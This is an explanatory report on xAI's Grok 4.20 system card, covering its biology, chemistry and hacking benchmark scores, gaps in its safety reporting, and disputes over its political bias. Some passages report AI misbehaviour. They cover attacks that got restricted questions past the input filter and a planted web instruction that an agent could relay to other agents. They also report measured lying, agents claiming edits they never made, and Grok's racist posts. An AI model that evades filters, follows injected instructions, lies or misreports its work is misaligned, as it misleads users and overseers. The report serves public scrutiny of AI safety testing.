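The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the biology and chemistry tests. The human baselines come from earlier research.

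| Subject | Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge, biology | WMDP | 87 | 91 | 61 |
| Hazardous knowledge, chemistry | WMDP | 83 | 90 | 43 |
| Practical problems in virology | VCT | 55 | 54 | 22 |
| Why a laboratory procedure failed | ProtocolQA | 76 | 79 | 79 |
| Reading figures in biology papers | FigQA | 29 | 66 | 77 |
| Multi-step genetic cloning problems | CloningScenarios | 45 | 67 | 60 |

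Making a working weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill, so a high score does not mean that Grok could guide a beginner to one. xAI also notes that the baselines probably understate how well experts would score on questions in their exact specialty.

In the card's text, xAI wrote that Grok 4.20 does worse than people on CloningScenarios, the last row, but in the card's table the model scored 67 percent and people scored 60 percent. The same sentence appears in the Grok 4.1 card, where it was true because that model scored 46 percent. xAI very probably copied the sentence and forgot to update it. xAI therefore didn't mention in the text that a Grok model had passed the human baseline on a test of multi-step reasoning in biology, which is the kind of change such a card should point out.

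The virology scores are also hard to compare across cards. xAI originally reported that Grok 4 scored 60 percent on VCT, but lowered this to 55 percent in the Grok 4.20 card without explanation. The earlier cards covered only the questions without images, so xAI may have switched to the full test. xAI also left out BioLP-bench, another test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although its framework lists BioLP-bench among the tests it uses.

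More importantly, the Grok 4.20 card doesn't report what share of restricted questions about biology and chemistry the model answers. xAI's second criterion for releasing a model is that this share is below 1 in 20. In the card, xAI says only that the input filter, a program that checks questions before the model sees them, stops "almost all direct requests". For Grok 4.1, xAI reported that the filter missed 3 percent of restricted biology questions asked directly and 20 percent of those that included an attack on the filter. In chemistry, it missed none of the direct questions and 12 percent of those with an attack. Grok might still refuse a question that gets past the filter, so these are not answer rates. But without either kind of figure for Grok 4.20, outsiders can't check whether it met the limit.

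xAI tested hacking with CyBench, a set of 40 exercises in which an agent breaks into a practice system without step-by-step help. Grok 4.20 solved 53 percent, compared with 43 percent for Grok 4, a difference of about four exercises. xAI concluded that the model did not substantially increase the risk, because it did not exceed the best models available. Under that standard, any model that was not the leader would pass, however dangerous the leader was. xAI had used a better standard in its framework, where it compared its models with human professionals.

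In the persuasion test, MakeMeSay, Grok tried to get a small, older Grok model to say a secret codeword within 15 turns, without using the word itself. The other model won if it guessed the word. Grok 4.20 succeeded in 8 percent of games, down from 13 percent for Grok 4. Tricking a model into saying a word has little in common with changing a person's mind about politics or money.

### Who checked the results

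xAI did not name the outside testers who checked an early snapshot of the model, and it did not publish their findings. If they found problems, the public can't tell whether xAI fixed them.

*AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found similar weaknesses across the industry. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical limits and genuinely independent audits. xAI does have two numerical limits, but it showed compliance with only one of them for Grok 4.20.

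xAI tested the team of agents much less than the single agent. Of the 25 measures in the system card, it reported multi-agent results for six, none of them from the agent tests, the audit or the dual-use tests. The most worrying gap is prompt injection. Several agents searching at once read more pages, so they are more likely to encounter a planted instruction. An agent that follows the instruction could pass the attacker's text to the others in a message, though the leader might catch the attack. Nobody has published a test of either possibility.

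Microsoft ran the only known outside safety test of Grok 4.20 with published conclusions. Those conclusions were unfavorable, which is more consistent with xAI's agent results than with the near-perfect refusals in its chat tests. But Microsoft sells the model, and it tested the version on its own platform.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). The assessment is dated January 22, almost four weeks before the beta, so it covers Grok with older models. A new language model also could not fix some of the problems the nonprofit found, such as poor age checks.

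### How later Grok models compare

xAI has become quicker to publish. Grok 4.5 launched to the public on July 9 without a model card, according to Forkast's *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5*, but the card followed within days. Grok 4.6's card bears the date of its launch. xAI corrected several of its safety results, including the one for lying, five days later.

The later models can't easily be compared with Grok 4.20, because xAI changed the tests. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) include no automated audit and no results for AgentHarm or AgentDojo. Those tests had exposed Grok 4.20's worst weaknesses, so it is unclear whether xAI fixed those weaknesses. The rate of lying fell to 0.67 percent with Grok 4.5, but xAI had stopped counting answers in which the model is obviously playing a role. By the same method, Grok 4.6 lied on 1.9 percent of questions.

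From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, compliance with harmful requests under a standard set of jailbreaks fell from 0.73 to 0.04 percent, but on another set, StrongREJECT, it rose from 1.5 to 3.9 percent. On xAI's own hacking test, Grok 4.6 helped with 6.9 percent of harmful or borderline requests, compared with 35.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Unnamed outside testers confirmed xAI's findings about Grok 4.6's hacking ability.

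The Grok 4.5 card, unlike the Grok 4.20 card, also includes an internal test of whether an agent claims to have done work it never did, such as an edit or a fix. A higher score means fewer invented claims. xAI reported 84 percent for Grok 4.5, compared with 65 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 59 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

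## The "non-woke" claim and political answers

Musk and xAI promoted Grok 4.20 as the only "non-woke" AI, but xAI's system card includes no test of the model's political slant. In an outside study, Grok 4.20 scored left of center on a questionnaire, as did every other model tested. When asked in the same study to vote on proposals from real Swiss referendums, it rejected almost all of them, whether progressive or conservative. Results for other Grok versions vary from left of center to clearly more conservative than rival models.

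### The stolen-land post

In a post dated February 17, the day the beta opened, Musk wrote that Grok 4.20 "is BASED" and called it "the only AI that doesn't equivocate" when asked whether America is on stolen land. He called the other models "weak sauce", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'*, and attached screenshots of four chatbots' answers.

Miller (2026), reporting for Fox News, summarized four chatbots' answers to whether the United States is on stolen land. ChatGPT's "short answer" was yes, Anthropic's Claude eventually answered yes, Google's Gemini called the matter complex, and Grok answered no. Landymore, in *Elon Musk Boasts That Grok Says America Isn’t Built on Stolen Land*, quoted more of the answers. Grok's began, "No, the United States is not simply 'on stolen land.'" It then called the phrase a modern slogan and argued that all habitable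 land has changed hands several times. Claude called the question contested and gave the case for each side.

The screenshots don't support the word "only". ChatGPT took the opposite side but answered as directly as Grok did, and Grok hedged slightly by saying "not simply".

Supporters posted similar comparisons over the next two weeks. When asked to answer yes or no on whether President Trump is racist, Grok answered no, while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini declined to choose. When asked whether Trump was right to authorize a strike on Iran, Grok answered yes, ChatGPT answered no, and Claude and Gemini answered that the question was too nuanced for either. An xAI spokesperson told Fox News that the model was "the only non-woke AI in existence" and that the "woke mind virus" had "lobotomized" every other major model.

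A single answer from each model is very weak evidence of how the models usually behave, because the same question can get different answers. If a model says no only 30 percent of the time, someone who asks ten times will get at least one "no" with a probability of

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%,

and can post that one. There is no evidence that Musk did this, but a screenshot can't rule it out. Landymore asked Grok about stolen land too and got nearly the opposite answer. Grok replied that many historians and legal scholars describe the way the country acquired much of its land as theft, coercion or treaty violation. That doesn't refute Musk either, since subscribers had to select Grok 4.20 in a menu and Landymore does not name the version he used.

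In all three examples, Grok's firm answer was the one American conservatives would be more likely to welcome. To show that Grok is direct in general, Musk would also have needed to include questions on which a firm answer would annoy conservatives.

### How a company can change a model's political answers

A company can influence a model's politics through training, through written instructions and through the sources the model consults.

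Training has the deepest effect. The mix of texts in the first stage affects which views a model treats as normal. In the second stage, graders score the model's answers, and it learns to give the kind they score higher. If a balanced answer earns 0.8 points and a flat "no" earns 0.6, for example, it learns to give balanced answers. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that models start near the political center and that the second stage moves them to the left. This can happen without the company intending it, because graders may prefer answers that match their own views. xAI trained Grok 4.20 with rewards based on both human and synthetic judgments, but has not disclosed how it rewarded political answers.

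Written instructions are quicker to change, since that only requires editing the system prompt. Musk and his supporters complained in 2025 that Grok was too "woke", and in July he said he was working on a fix. Willison recorded an instruction from that month telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Around the same time, Grok produced racist and pro-Nazi posts on X. In its July 12 account of the incident, xAI blamed a different set of instructions. Willison also passed on the programmer Ian Bicking's objection that a small prompt change could not push other companies' models that far. If Bicking is right, Grok's training had left it unusually easy to sway with a prompt.

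The Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) seems to include a repair. It tells the model to reject any of its own earlier "inappropriate or vulgar" output that appears in search results. It also lets Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer or a particular format on a subjective political question. Grok 4.20's one-word answers about Trump and Iran suggest that this rule was no longer in the prompt or that the model didn't apply it.

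Instructions can have unintended effects. According to FlowingData (2025), The New York Times asked Grok questions from an ideology survey before and after xAI's updates. By July 11, 2025, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

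When a model searches before answering, its answer also depends on what it searches for. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking Grok 4 for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. On his first attempt, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder reported similar searches for questions about abortion, the First Amendment and immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango. Grok 4's system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk, but it did contain one to find sources from all sides on contentious topics.

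When the news agency AFP ran its own test, Grok referred to Musk on only some questions, according to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*. On the New York mayoral election, it studied polls, then checked Musk's posts and wrote that one candidate's proposals might conflict with "Elon's vision".

These reports concern Grok 4 and don't show that Grok 4.20 does the same. Willison could see Grok 4's search, but checking Grok 4.20 would be harder because xAI hides the sub-agents' searches from developers who use the multi-agent version.

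### Grok 4.20 in 48 Swiss referendums

Barmettler tested Grok 4.20 in two ways. The first used Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views. It asks, for example, whether the country should have a national minimum wage. Barmettler compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. All the models were close together, left of the parliament's average position, so on this test Grok 4.20 showed the same lean that Musk attributes to its rivals.

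For the second test, Barmettler gave leading models the official summaries of 48 proposals on which the Swiss had voted between March 2021 and March 2026, including a ban on face coverings and a climate law. The models could answer only yes or no. Asked in German, Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 of the 48. It rejected 91 percent of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and 94 percent of those where yes was the conservative vote, a difference of less than one proposal.

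Barmettler interprets this as an aversion to change, not as a lean to the left or right. Left-wing parties call for change more often, so a model that votes no on almost every proposal will agree with them less often, even if it isn't conservative. The French company Mistral's model was similar, voting yes on 17 percent of proposals, while most of the others voted yes on close to half.

Grok 4.20 was less decisive when it had more to read, and its votes also shifted. Neither result fits a model that never equivocates. Given more background, it failed to give a usable yes or no in roughly a quarter of cases in German and at least half in French. Barmettler counted ambiguous and rambling replies as refusals, so some of these may have been long answers. When the German text included both sides' arguments, the share of yes votes among those it cast rose from 6 to 25 percent.

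The study is a limited test of Musk's claim. Swiss issues differ from American ones, and Grok isn't restricted to one-word answers in the app. Barmettler also used the API with his own system prompt, so the results don't reflect any instructions xAI gives Grok in the app.

### Tests of other Grok versions

Grok 4.3 is the closest model to Grok 4.20 whose political answers have been tested in detail. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, compared it with five rivals before Sweden's September election. They gave each model 77 writing tasks on each of 107 proposals, including essays, speeches and social media posts. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated whether each text supported the proposal, opposed it or balanced both sides. Human raters had not yet checked its ratings.

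When the request did not specify a side, Grok 4.3 usually wrote one-sided texts in favor of the proposal on 50 of the 107 issues, compared with 2 for OpenAI's model. OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 issues, compared with 9 for Grok. Grok also stood out on migration, crime and gender. The table gives average positions from −2 (entirely against) to +2 (entirely in favor).

| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
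|---|---|---|
| Health and school staff must report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |

All six models tended to write in favor of any proposal, so the gaps between models are more informative than the scores. Grok was more conservative on all five of these proposals, although the two on gender point in opposite directions. Across all the issues with known party positions, however, it was equally close to the center-left Social Democrats and the center-right Moderates.

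The same data also show how misleading a single prompt can be. Grok wrote 11 texts entirely in favor of a third legal gender, 20 entirely against it and 25 that were neutral or balanced, and anyone could pick a screenshot from that set to "prove" either view. Bruinsma and colleagues had set the temperature to zero, so the differences came mainly from the writing task.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-play in 20 scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok, in a version available by March 2026, averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much that the standard error of this average was about

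30.8 / √20 ≈ 6.9.

The result is therefore compatible with this Grok having no political lean. It is much better evidence that this Grok was to the right of the other models.

Grok 4 looked more ordinary in two tests from 2025. The software company Promptfoo rated it and three rivals on a seven-point scale in *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reports that all four came out left of center on 2,500 political statements, with Claude Opus 4 nearest to neutral.

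Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each with one request from the left and one from the right, and checked whether models helped equally with both, AiNews reported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models 95, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*. Anthropic used one of its own models as the grader, though Claude did not score highest. A model can do well on this test and still favor one side when asked for its own view.

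### xAI's own bias tests

xAI has tested several Grok models for political bias, but it has published no result for Grok 4.20.

| Model | Test | Result (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Soft bias, scored 0 to 1 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | Soft bias | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast, non-reasoning | Soft bias | 0.89 |
| Grok 4.1 | None reported | – |
| Grok 4.20 | None reported | – |
| Grok 4.5 | Epistemic bias | 20.4% |
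| Grok 4.6 | None reported | – |

For the soft-bias test, xAI asked Grok pairs of mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. Another model compared the tone of the two answers and scored each pair 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some bias or 1 for significant bias. The scores don't show which side Grok's answers favored.

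The scores for Grok 4 Fast come from xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). An average of 0.79 means at least about 58 percent of the pairs showed significant bias, even if all the others showed some bias. The instructions in Grok 4's system prompt may explain much of its lower score, since xAI found that they sharply reduced political bias.

In July 2026, xAI introduced the name "epistemic bias" for a similar comparison in the Grok 4.5 card. The term covers both framing facts in favor of one side and expressing opinions where the model "should stay neutral". xAI gave no scores for rival models, so Grok 4.5's score of 20.4 percent doesn't show whether it was more or less biased than they were. Under this definition, the answer Musk praised in his February post would count as biased if stolen land is a question on which a model should stay neutral.

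### Whether a firm answer is a biased one

Musk's supporters argue that other chatbots are too careful and try to please everyone. They also have some evidence that these chatbots lean left. Most studies find leading models left of center, while the evidence on Grok is mixed, according to the review in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026). ChatGPT's firm answers on stolen land and Iran also fit the claim of a lean. Balance can mislead too, since a chatbot that presents two sides on whether vaccines cause autism leaves its user worse informed than one that says they don't.

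OpenAI rejects the charge. The company says in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction, and it told Fox News that, by its own test, fewer than 0.01 percent of responses in real use show any. Companies also have a commercial reason to look neutral, because a US executive order of July 2025 aims to keep "woke" AI out of government (Axios, *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, 2025).

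Critics of Grok reply that a firm answer to a contested question takes a side, however plainly it is put. Landymore instead objects that Grok's answer is false. He thinks the land obviously was stolen, so he wants a different firm answer rather than a neutral one. Bruinsma and colleagues doubt that perfect neutrality is possible, because "neutrality" has several meanings that can conflict. For instance, a model could give both sides equal space or divide the space in proportion to the evidence for each.

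Much of the dispute comes from treating directness, neutrality and accuracy as the same thing. Grok 4.20's votes on the short Swiss summaries were direct and fairly neutral between left and right. OpenAI's model in the Swedish study was neutral but not direct. Accuracy can conflict with directness, since Grok 4.20 got its record-low hallucination rate largely by declining to answer.

A statement can also be both accurate and slanted. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) gives an example from Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. Wikipedia reports neutrally that Ohio's governor signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". That description may be true, but a program that classifies political text labeled Grokipedia's sentence as supporting conservatives and Wikipedia's as not supporting them, both with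 near certainty.

The stolen-land question is partly factual and partly a matter of judgment. It is well documented that the United States took much of its land by force and by breaking treaties, and that it bought some of it. Whether "stolen" describes all of it depends on which laws and moral standards one applies to the past. Grok's point that land has changed hands everywhere may be relevant to whether America is unusual, but it doesn't show that the country acquired its land fairly. A plain "yes" is incomplete too, because it leaves out the land the country bought.
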